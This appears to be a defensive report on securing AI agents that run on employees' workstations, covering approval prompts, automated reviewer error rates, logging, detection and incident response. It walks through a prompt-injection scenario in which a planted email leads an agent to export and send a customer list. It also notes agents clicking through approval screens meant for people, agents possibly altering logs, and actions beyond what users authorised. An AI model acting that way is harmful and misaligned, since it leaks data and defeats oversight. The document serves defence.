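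### Who should write the request

The details are only useful if they are true. A misled agent writing its own summary might describe the email as a renewal offer and leave out the attachment. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted actor whose actions the runtime must control. By that reasoning, the harness should write the request from the actual tool call and take the reason from the account manager's own instruction.

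Hossain and colleagues built their approval requests this way. A trusted recorder logs each call the agent makes and tracks which data the agent used to create each file, so renaming the customer list would not hide where it came from. An approval covers only the exact action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment afterwards, the system has to check again.

The approval request also has to appear somewhere the agent can't answer it. Hossen's agents clicked through an approval screen meant for a person, and an agent that controls the account manager's desktop might do the same with an ordinary pop-up window.

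The recorder can't capture everything. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor that uses its records detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80 with a full record but only 51 when part of the record was missing. If the agent only clicks, the harness may not be able to describe what the account manager is approving, which is another reason to use connectors for actions that need approval.

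### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they look more closely when asked about the work itself.

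Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. In each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, roughly as many as the account manager would see in a day if the harness asked before every call. People may be more careful with their own files, since mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make an automated reviewer the default.

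Fatigue can also lead people to turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

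There is less evidence from office work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 paid participants realistic tasks with a compromised agent, including managing email and choosing between job candidates. Participants noticed a risk 8.6% of the time with a standing disclaimer and 25.0% of the time with an alert that interrupted them. For the email task, the alert raised the rate only from 9.3% to 15%. The researchers attribute this to the effort of checking an email. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they approved an action, but it gives little reason to expect office workers to review an agent's actions better than programmers do.

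### Letting a second model review routine actions

An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or denies an action in place of the user. OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, examines actions that would go outside the agent's sandbox. The feature changes who reviews a request but doesn't give the agent any new permissions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. After a denial, the agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user.

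Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer denies three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's error rates. The table combines them with Anthropic's. All the figures come from coding.

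| Reviewer and test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions beyond what the user had authorised | 52 real actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, attempts to send data out | 1,000 synthetic actions | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic, ordinary work | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |
| OpenAI, actions beyond what the user had authorised | Synthetic cases | 9.7% missed |
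| OpenAI, prompt injection | Synthetic cases | 0.7% missed |
| OpenAI, requests to leave the sandbox | Real requests | 0.9% denied, rightly or wrongly |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Office requests are often just as unclear about what the user has agreed to. If the account manager writes "sort out the renewal", a reviewer has to guess whether she wants the agent to send the email.

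The best argument for automated reviewers is that they leave people with fewer requests, which they might then read properly. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, so only three questions reached the user. An automated reviewer may also do the job better than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, but allowed six that the testers blocked.

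Asking for approval less often may not be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The remaining requests also have to show what is at stake. None of these studies tested how people respond to a few well-written requests a day in an ordinary office.

The main objection is that the reviewer is another fallible model. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Auto-review wrongly approved some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Auto-review also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox. An office reviewer that checked only changes and outgoing messages would similarly miss an agent reading records it didn't need.

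Users may also find it hard to tell what an AI reviewer will allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, including Cowork and ChatGPT. It found that users of the commercial products often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

Some tests are also weak evidence that automated reviewers work. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The same evaluation is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

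Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on office work as an automatic gate that blocked any action it flagged or couldn't assess. With one small model as the agent, harmful actions went ahead in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without the gate. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, compared with 104 without the gate. The monitor applies the user's restrictions to recorded events and doesn't use another model to judge actions, so these results can't be generalized to products that use one.

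A firm can use both automated and human review if it decides in advance which actions always need a person. An automated reviewer can handle routine changes inside the firm, but its approval shouldn't be enough to send a customer a price. OpenAI says advisory checks, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

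Office products already use automated review, although the published error rates come from coding. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, an automated check replaces the employee's approval of each action. According to Anthropic, new tasks start in this mode by default on Pro, Max and Team plans but not on Enterprise plans. Even on Enterprise plans, tasks in Cowork's Chrome side panel start in this mode, and employees can switch modes during any session unless an administrator has disabled automatic approval. Changing the default therefore doesn't ensure that a person approves every outgoing email. Removing the connector's send action is more reliable, because the account manager then has to send the email herself.

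## How can a company monitor and stop the agent?

Permissions and approvals sometimes fail, so a firm also needs to notice when an agent is doing harm and be able to stop it. The first step is attribution, or working out whether the agent or the employee took an action. When the agent uses the account manager's login, the mail service and the CRM log everything under her name. An export of the customer list looks the same whether she wanted it for a sales meeting or the agent was following an instruction planted by a criminal.

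### Joining the logs

Four kinds of log can help a company monitor the agent. The service's log is the best evidence of what happened to the data. Security software on the PC can record which programs ran and which files they saved. A network gateway, which passes traffic between the company and the internet, can record where data went and how much was sent. The harness can record the employee's request, the agent's tool calls and any approvals. OpenAI also describes access gateways, which check individual requests and can therefore record what the agent tried to do and under whose authority.

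Suppose the agent works in the account manager's everyday browser and the criminal's attack succeeds. The joined logs might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Harness | The account manager asks for a draft of the renewal email |
| 10:00:20 | Mail service | Her account opens the customer's thread |
| 10:00:51 | Harness | The agent clicks a point on the CRM's reports page |
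| 10:00:52 | CRM | Her account exports 50 customer records |
| 10:00:53 | PC | Chrome saves a spreadsheet in her Downloads folder |
| 10:01:20 | Harness | The agent clicks a point on the mail page, without asking her |
| 10:01:21 | Network gateway | Her PC uploads 2 MB to the mail service |
| 10:01:22 | Mail service | Her account sends the buyer a message with an attachment |

The CRM's log doesn't show whether the agent made an export, and the harness's log doesn't show what a click did. An investigator has to match entries in the two logs by user and time, which works only if the clocks agree and the account manager wasn't using the CRM herself at that moment. If the harness logged nothing around the time of an export, the account manager could have made it herself, or a malicious add-on could have made it with a copy of her cookie, and the PC's log might show which.

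According to Microsoft, when an agent runs in its own Windows session, Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent's account, so investigators can use the PC's log to tell the agent's activity from the employee's. But if the employee signs the agent in to the CRM with her own login, the CRM's log will still show only her name.

More logging doesn't always help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents' long reasoning chains produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, which can make useful entries hard to find. They add that a tool may operate outside the part of the system that the company monitors.

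### The minimum useful record

OpenAI's August 2026 guide lists six things a firm should collect at a minimum. The table applies them to the renewal task and compares them with what Cowork sends by default through OpenTelemetry, a common format for streaming activity records from software to a firm's monitoring system.

| OpenAI's minimum | In the renewal task | Cowork's default stream |
|---|---|---|
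| Who asked, which agent, which task | The account manager, her agent, this renewal | Her email address, with identifiers for the session and the prompt |
| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive text minimised | The thread it read and the rules that applied | The folders she connected, but not the text of her request |
| Action and destination | Send one email to the buyer's address | The tool's name, but not details such as the recipient |
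| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Whether she approved the email | Whether she or an automatic rule decided |
| Result and effect | A message went out with 50 records attached | Success or failure, but not what changed |
| Links to other security records | The matching mail and CRM entries | One identifier shared by all Cowork events from the same prompt |

The default stream therefore falls short of OpenAI's minimum, mainly because it omits the destination and the effect. According to Anthropic, a firm can add the tools' arguments without the employees' prompts. That should reveal the recipient, although the arguments of a call that sends an email may also include some of the email's text. The firm has to find the effect in the logs of the mail service and the CRM. Those logs won't normally contain Cowork's prompt identifier, so the firm still has to match entries by time.

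In an investigation, the firm can use the approval record to tell whether a person, a model or a standing permission let the email go out. If the account manager had set Cowork to approve actions automatically, the record in recent versions can show whether the automated check allowed the call, blocked it, gave no usable verdict or couldn't run. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases.

In July 2026, Clinton wrote that Cowork activity was missing from both Anthropic's audit logs and its Compliance API, which a firm's reviewers use to retrieve records of Claude use. Anthropic has since added transcripts of Cowork sessions to the API, at first as a beta for Enterprise customers, according to its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The API now also covers the built-in chat of the Claude in Chrome extension (Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*). The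 audit log that an owner can download is a separate and much narrower export. Anthropic's *Compliance API* doesn't specify whether this log includes Cowork activity, so a firm that relies on the log for audits should check with a test task.

A transcript contains what the employee asked, what Claude answered, and the text of tool calls and results. Anthropic stresses that the transcript doesn't show what happened on the device. It also has placeholders instead of images, so an investigator can't see the screenshots that led to a click. The API covers local sessions only while employees are signed in with the firm's Enterprise account, so it has no transcript of screen control done through a personal subscription.

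The logs also need protection from the agent. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in their malicious-insider scenario. By default, Cowork sends its event stream from the employee's device, so a program that took control of the PC could perhaps stop or alter events before they were sent. Anthropic records the transcripts on its servers as each request arrives, which makes them harder to suppress. A firm is better off with both the event stream and the transcripts if it can afford them.

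### Finding agents nobody approved

None of this covers an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone. Clinton points out that such agents send the firm no telemetry and generally have no off switch. The firm has to find them through the PC itself.

In February 2026, Microsoft published searches that security teams could run over records of the programs on their PCs. One searched file names and commands from the past 30 days for "openclaw" and two other names for the agent. Another looked for the agent starting a command shell or a download tool. These searches are easy to run, but an employee or attacker might avoid them by renaming the agent.

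Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its Defender security software and Intune would discover local agents on Windows, beginning with OpenClaw. Microsoft says Defender's preview recognised more than 20 products by June, including Claude Desktop, ChatGPT Desktop and several coding agents. Defender can list each agent's user, device and detected connectors, and show whether the agent approves its own actions. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was adding 35 types of local agent, bringing the total to 60.

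Defender could still miss a lot. According to Microsoft, the June preview covered only Windows PCs that the firm had enrolled, with a particular licence and with Defender's antivirus in active mode. It would miss an employee's own laptop, a Mac, and probably many PCs where another company's antivirus does the main work. The June list also included no browser extensions except those for a code editor, and no browsers with built-in agents. An account manager is most likely to use these kinds of agent, and the later additions may include some of them.

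Finding a program reveals little about what it does. Defender counts one agent for each combination of user, device and product, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears once. If Defender finds Claude Desktop on the account manager's PC, the firm still has to check whether she uses it to answer questions or to operate the CRM. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, but that figure doesn't show how many agents remain unregistered.

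Defender can also watch some agents as they run and block malicious instructions. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, describes the range of protected agents as "narrow but important". Some agents report their activity to Defender through hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's cycle. For certain agents without hooks, Defender inspects the traffic between the agent and its model. According to Appel, in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, this inspection doesn't work for agents that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, or certificate pinning. A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates, so it refuses intercepted connections.

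### How well does detection work?

If the agent has its own account, or its harness reports every call, the firm doesn't need to guess whether the agent or the employee acted. Guessing is much less reliable. In *Broken Gates*, the results of Cloudflare's bot check varied from one agent to another, and a firm trying to identify an agent's actions in a CRM log has less information than that check had, because the log may contain only a name, a time and an action.

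Detecting harm is a different problem, since most of what an agent does is legitimate. Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed many more violations when part of its record was missing, so companies have reason to fix gaps in their logs before buying a more advanced detector. The agencies add that detection models are usually trained on normal behaviour, so they may not detect an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity until something else goes wrong.

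False alarms could overwhelm a small security team. Suppose 20 account managers each give their agents ten tasks a day and each task takes five tool calls, making 1,000 calls a day. Anthropic's automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary coding actions. A detector with the same error rate would raise four false alarms a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. If the firm suffered one real attack that year and the detector caught it, roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The error rate for office work could be quite different, but real alarms would be a small minority at any plausible rate.

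There is little evidence on how quickly companies detect agent incidents. Clinton expected Anthropic's monitoring to reveal anything unexpected from its incident-response agent "in minutes, not weeks", but he gives no measured times. He also cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. That average covers insider incidents in general, so it is only weak evidence of how long an agent incident might last. The coding assistant that NordLayer observed kept exposing credentials for three weeks.

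OpenAI's guide doesn't report detection times either, and Microsoft's documentation for Defender's agent discovery gives no figures for missed agents or false identifications. The discovery preview didn't raise alerts, so someone had to check the inventory. Without independent measurements of these products, a firm should treat the vendors' claims as unverified and run its own test. It could plant a harmless instruction in a test mailbox, let an agent read it, and time how long the security team takes to notice and stop the agent. OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

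In the timeline, the agent emailed out the customer list 77 seconds after the account manager made her request. Even if an alert came after only five minutes, it would be too late to stop that email, but the company could still stop the agent from taking anything else.

### Why stopping the agent doesn't end its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations. If the security team stops the harness, the agent makes no more calls, but its tokens may still work for anyone who has copied them. If the team only revokes the tokens, the agent can't use them for new requests. It can still finish work that doesn't need them, such as uploading a file it has already downloaded, and it may try another route into the CRM.

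The firm needs to know what each stop control covers. Cowork has a single switch that turns off connectors for every user, including in sessions already running. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can instead turn off connectors for one group or disable a connector's write actions. The switch Clinton describes applies to connectors, so a firm whose agents also use the browser or the screen needs a way to stop that activity too. Closing the account manager's laptop may not stop the agent if the session runs on Anthropic's servers.

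Some controls are fast enough to enforce a ban but too slow to interrupt an export in an emergency. When an administrator blocked OpenClaw through the Agent 365 preview, the new policy took between 15 minutes and eight hours to reach the firm's PCs, according to Microsoft. It also blocked only the common ways of running the program.

Software can react faster than a security team. According to JC, Microsoft's October announcement included controls that reassess an agent's risk as it works and can restrict its access, require human approval or stop it. Anthropic offers firms inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to the firm's own security server so that the server can block it before it reaches the model. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that the firm has already approved, which seems right given the likely number of false alarms. A false alarm that pauses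 one agent's outgoing email wastes a few minutes, far less than one that signs out a whole sales team.

### Responding to the stolen customer list

Suppose an alert about the export reaches the security team at 10:06. The response could go as follows:

1. **Halt the task.** The team stops the agent on the PC and any remote session, helper agent or scheduled run connected to it. It saves the harness's records before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything.
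2. **End the service sessions.** The team signs the account manager out of the identity service, so that single sign-on can't reopen her accounts, and then out of mail, the CRM and every other service she had open. Those services keep their own sessions, which may outlast the one at the identity service.
3. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes the connectors' tokens and any that the agent or its add-ons stored on the PC. A password reset alone isn't enough. The team then tries an old token to confirm that the service rejects it.
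4. **Look for lasting changes.** In the mailbox, the team checks for forwarding rules, new delegates and newly approved apps. Microsoft also warns of scheduled runs, altered agent tasks and tools that keep a permanent approval. In the CRM, the team looks for changed contract dates and for notes that could mislead another agent later.
5. **Check what left.** The mail service's log shows the attachment and its recipient, and the CRM's log shows which records the file contained. The team also looks for copies in chat, online storage and web forms, and for the same planted message in colleagues' mailboxes.
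6. **Repair and restart.** The team reverses the changes it can, rebuilds the agent's environment and removes the CRM export permission before the account manager uses the agent again.

The company can stop the agent and revoke its tokens in either order. If an add-on has copied the tokens, an attacker may be using them from elsewhere, so one person should revoke them while another stops the agent. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected so that other work can continue. To do this, the company must know which authority the attacker used, and such narrow revocation is hardly possible when the agent shares the account manager's login.

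In step 5, the team has to distinguish what the agent attempted from what it completed. If the export of the list was blocked, the team has reason to investigate the email that prompted it. If the list reached the buyer's mailbox, that is a disclosure, and the firm may have to tell all 50 customers. OpenAI bases an incident's severity on completed effects and on the harm that is still possible, including to other agents in the firm.

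### Employee privacy

The records that help an investigator can also expose employees' private information. An employee might ask an agent to reword a request for sick leave, or a manager might ask it to compare two people's performance reviews. If the firm keeps the full text of these exchanges, its security staff can read HR data that the HR system would not show them. The log store is also an attractive target for attackers because it combines data from every service the agents use.

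Anthropic warns that any personal data or credentials in a local session's transcript appear unmasked. It keeps captured local sessions for six years unless the firm has set its own retention period. Six years may suit a firm with strict record-keeping duties, but it is a long time to keep a note about someone's illness. A firm that enables the Compliance API for security should choose the period deliberately.

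In July, Clinton wrote that the event stream included the text of prompts. Current versions of the desktop app now leave out prompts, responses and tool details by default, though an administrator can add them. Some older versions still send such content when nobody has configured the setting, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. During an upgrade, a firm could therefore collect some employees' prompts and not others'. Explicitly setting the policy to send no content avoids this on every version that supports the setting.

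Metadata can be sensitive too. Cowork's stream always includes the paths of the folders an employee connects, and a folder name like "Grievance against my manager" is revealing on its own. Anthropic suggests filtering or redacting such fields when they reach the firm's systems. API error messages need the same treatment, because they can repeat part of a request.

OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions an investigator needs while minimising the content. The account manager's firm could always store the times, tools, destinations and approvals, but open a transcript only when an alert or complaint justifies it. A second person, perhaps from HR, could approve each request to read one, and the firm could log who did so. This slows an investigation slightly, but the team can still halt the agent and revoke its tokens without reading anyone's prompts.

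The firm should tell employees what it records before they start using the agent. The law on monitoring staff varies by country, and some firms will have to consult employee representatives first. Employees who discover a secret log may also switch to personal accounts the firm can't see.

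## Should agents run on employee workstations at all?

A firm could avoid much of this work by keeping agents off employees' PCs. Security agencies, analysts and the companies that sell agents disagree about whether it should, partly because they have different agents and tasks in mind.

### Low-risk tasks only

The Five Eyes agencies take the strictest general position. In May 2026 guidance, available from the Australian Signals Directorate, they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their reason is that security practices, tests and standards are still immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

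They also ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a firm might automate it more safely another way or stop doing it. A CRM template could fill in a customer's name, price and renewal date without reading any email. The account manager needs an agent only if the letter has to respond to what the customer wrote.

If a task does suit an agent, the agencies recommend that the firm isolate the agent, give it the least access the task requires, and add access and autonomy in stages, taking them back after failures. They also recommend that the firm, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

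The agencies don't say exactly what counts as low-risk. They suggest that firms classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The renewal email is a borderline case because one customer's contract price is confidential, but a leak would do limited damage. The guidance also describes controls for riskier actions, such as human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so the agencies seem to expect some firms to use agents for riskier work than they advise. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary, which is a little stronger than the original.

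The agencies have no product to sell, but they also write for defence and critical infrastructure, and they have more reason to worry about a breach than about an account manager losing an hour of work.

### OpenClaw on an ordinary PC

Microsoft's best-known warning is about one product, OpenClaw. In February 2026, the company described it as untrusted code that runs with lasting credentials and said it was not appropriate for a standard work or personal PC. Microsoft said a firm that has to evaluate OpenClaw should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts and non-sensitive data that exist only for the agent. It added that the right decision for most firms may be not to deploy OpenClaw. The warning was still on Microsoft's website in September.

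In June, Microsoft announced that two of OpenClaw's main components now ran "securely" on Windows with the help of MXC, Microsoft's container system for agents. MXC has since left preview, which should make the container more dependable. But the February advice about credentials and data still applies, because OpenClaw can read the account manager's mail from inside a container if she connects it to her mailbox.

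Microsoft had a commercial interest in both articles. The February article matches its recommendations to Microsoft security products, and the June article promotes Windows, Agent 365 and cloud PCs.

In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave similar advice in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). It tells firms to keep the agent off primary work devices that contain sensitive data and to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one "all-powerful" agent. It also says a person should approve payments, deletions of critical data and external messages sent on the firm's behalf. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over ten of them critical. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel. If the account manager connected the agent to a channel with outside guests,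 a guest could give it orders without hiding them in an email.

IMDA warns that basic containers and virtual machines may not isolate OpenClaw well enough, because containers share the host's kernel. That reason doesn't apply to a full virtual machine, which runs its own kernel.

IMDA doesn't want firms to avoid agents altogether. It describes a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks users to accept the risk deliberately rather than through default settings they overlooked. Microsoft, Tencent and AIDX, a company that tests AI systems, contributed to the document, so it isn't fully independent of the industry.

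The security vendor Sophos is more pessimistic about the trade-off. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, it says that OpenClaw is safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and that even experienced firms would struggle to secure it and still get useful work from it. For example, an agent can't write a customer's renewal email without access to that customer's data.

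Advice about OpenClaw doesn't automatically apply to a product such as Cowork. Microsoft distinguishes managed agents, which vendors run and update centrally, from self-hosted agents, for which the firm must provide most of the protection itself. However, a managed agent in the account manager's everyday browser has the same access to her service sessions as a self-hosted one, so the warning about sensitive data is still relevant.

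### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists reasons including prompt injection, passwords lost to phishing sites and mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training.

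It also warns that an AI browser may send the contents of open tabs to the AI provider's servers for processing. IMDA gives a similar warning about OpenClaw, which typically relies on an outside model. The counts of disclosure routes in the renewal task exclude this transfer because the data goes to a supplier, not an attacker. A separate browser profile or a cloud PC doesn't prevent it. The firm has to decide whether the provider's contract and security are good enough for the data.

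Gartner would allow an AI browser if the company using it had assessed the AI service behind it and found its security acceptable, and if employees kept highly sensitive data out of the browser's tabs while using the AI features. Executives at two vendors told TechNewsWorld that such an assessment was impractical because AI companies don't let customers audit their models and may change their terms.

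The ban has become harder to apply since December. Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure* explains that Gartner objected to browsers that fill in forms and act within logged-in sessions. Chrome can now do this too. Most firms could not block Chrome, so they would have to turn off its agent features instead. A rule based on what a browser may do will last longer than one written for Atlas, which has already closed.

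Gartner (2026) took a more graduated view in May, warning that firms which apply the same controls to every agent will either hold back simple ones or give powerful ones too much freedom. It describes four levels of autonomy:

- An agent that observes can only read defined sources and show the result to the person who asked.
- An agent that advises can also draft, but a person carries out every action.
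- An agent that acts with approval needs a person's consent for each action.
- An autonomous agent acts within set limits, and people review exceptions and logs.

Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the browser advice. A firm can follow both positions by blocking browser agents for now and allowing agents with narrower access. Gartner also predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027 because of gaps they discover only after an incident. The announcement doesn't explain how Gartner made this forecast, and Gartner sells advice on avoiding that outcome.

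### Does a ban drive agents out of sight?

Clinton argues that a firm which refuses its employees' requests for agents will get agents it can't monitor or switch off, while one that approves them without controls will get incidents. He advises security chiefs to aim for risk they can see and limit, because waiting for zero risk "means waiting forever". Anthropic enables an agent for a small group, watches its activity records and then expands access. Clinton thinks most unapproved use begins because the official route is too slow. In Anthropic's compliance work, he says, employees who weren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform that the security team could see.

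Anthropic benefits if firms accept this argument, since it sells an agent they could approve. But others with different interests make similar points. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* predicts that employees who can't run OpenClaw on a company PC will run it on a personal laptop connected to the same email and Slack accounts. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology is already in use throughout companies.

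The prediction is plausible, but it assumes that the firm lets personal laptops access its email. If the mail service accepts only company PCs, the account manager can't simply connect OpenClaw at home. She could still forward or copy text by hand, which is slower and exposes less.

A firm can also ban one agent while offering another. If it blocks OpenClaw but provides a limited agent that drafts renewal emails, an employee who writes those emails has little reason to get around the ban. Clinton's argument is therefore a good reason to offer an approved agent, but a weaker one for allowing any particular agent on a workstation.

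Some organisations have chosen a ban. The Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot barred OpenClaw from their networks, and Meta followed after an internal incident, according to the security vendor Adversa AI. China's technology ministry barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned companies and government agencies. It is unclear whether employees complied, and there seems to be no published comparison of unapproved use in these organisations and in firms that offered an alternative.

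### How much unapproved use is there?

The available figures mostly come from companies that sell security products, whose customers may differ from other firms. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* reports that Token Security found unauthorised OpenClaw installations at 22% of its enterprise customers, and that more than half of these had privileged access. The article's headline misstates this as 22% of installations being unauthorised.

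Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* reports that the security company CrowdStrike detected OpenClaw on company machines without the companies' approval. Employees had connected such agents to email, cloud storage and customer records, sometimes weeks before anyone noticed. The article gives no count.

The data-security vendor Cyberhaven found at least one user of the Atlas browser in 27.7% of organisations, and in 67% of technology companies, according to a summary by AllMind. These shares can be high even if few employees use Atlas, because a firm counts if it has a single user. If one employee in 1,000 used Atlas, a firm with 325 employees would have about a 28% chance of having at least one user.

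Other figures are even harder to interpret. ITPro reports a claim by the software vendor ServiceNow that 88% of UK firms had an "agentic security incident" in the past year, but an incident could be anything from a blocked request to a serious breach. The Nation Thailand's *Gartner Unveils Top Cybersecurity Trends for 2026* reports that most employees use personal AI tools for work and enter sensitive company data into them. Those tools include chatbots, which can't act in the CRM.

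*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also calls uncertainty about agents' reliability and security a barrier to adoption. It puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. The paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of whom work for companies that develop AI.

Unapproved agents clearly turn up in companies, but none of these figures measures what share of firms allow agents on employees' PCs or how much access the agents usually get. A survey to measure this would need a representative sample of firms and would have to distinguish chatbots from agents that can use an employee's logins.

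### Anthropic's four questions

The security team at Anthropic asks four questions about each proposed agent. Clinton recommends that other firms use these questions to work out the conditions under which they would approve an agent. The table shows the answers for the renewal task in two set-ups.

| Question | In her everyday browser | With connectors that only read mail, create drafts and read the CRM |
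|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | The customer's emails, and any other message or web page it opens | The customer's emails, and possibly others in her mailbox |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Anything she can do in her services, under her name | Read and save drafts, with authority she has delegated |
| What is the blast radius? | The whole customer list, changed records or a redirected salary | A misleading draft, or other customers' data in a draft that she sends |
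| What can the firm observe? | Clicks in the harness's log, and only her name in the CRM's | Each tool call, which the firm can match with the services' logs |

To estimate the blast radius, Clinton multiplies scope by severity. The everyday browser would score high on both.

Clinton is too generous in saying that an agent that takes in no untrusted content has near-zero agent-specific risk and that the firm should move quickly. The coding assistant that NordLayer observed did harm without any attacker, and Anthropic's incident-response agent changed its behaviour after an upgrade even though it took in only internal content. A firm should therefore answer the third question even when the answer to the first is "nothing", and go through all four again whenever the model changes. Clinton himself advises designing controls for the model a firm will have in six months.

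Two firms could also give identical answers to these questions and reach different decisions. This is intentional, because Clinton wants people with the authority to accept a risk to do so deliberately. But a firm should add the Five Eyes agencies' question about whether the task needs an agent, since none of the four covers it.

### Three set-ups for the renewal task

The account manager's firm could allow an agent in different ways. In the first set-up below, the agent works in her everyday browser without approvals. In the second, it stays on her PC but has its own browser profile, which can open only the CRM, through a view-only account. It reads mail and saves drafts through a connector that can't send, and it has no command shell or control of the wider desktop. In the third, it works on a cloud PC or spare computer, with its own mail account and a CRM account that can view her 50 customers.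 She shares the email threads it needs.

| Set-up | Remaining data exposure | Actions possible without approval | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her full session | Her mailbox, chat, 50 customers and her own HR data, plus whatever single sign-on opens | All 16 service-action pairs, with 12 disclosure routes | None, until something goes wrong |
| Restricted profile, drafts only | Her whole mailbox and 50 customers | Reading, and saving drafts | She checks and sends each email, and updates the CRM herself |
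| Isolated machine, own account | 50 customers and the threads she shares | Reading, and sending from its own address unless the firm blocks this | Sharing threads, moving files, extra licences and upkeep |

The third set-up exposes less of her mail than the second, but if the agent's own mailbox can send, the criminal in the customer's mailbox could get all 50 customers' records through it. The firm can prevent this by limiting the agent to drafts in that mailbox too. An isolated machine is most valuable for an agent that runs code or installs add-ons.

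For OpenClaw, Microsoft would go further and allow only non-sensitive data on the machine. The exposure would be very small, but the agent couldn't do the renewal task because the customer's contract is confidential.

None of these positions comes with measurements, so each set-up's effect on workload is hard to estimate. Suppose the account manager takes ten minutes to write a renewal email and two minutes to check a draft. For ten emails a day, an agent limited to drafts would save her 80 minutes. An agent that also sent the emails would save 100, but only if she stopped checking them. The extra 20 minutes seem a poor reason to give it her full session. For this task, the second set-up is the best compromise, provided the firm accepts that the agent can read her whole mailbox.

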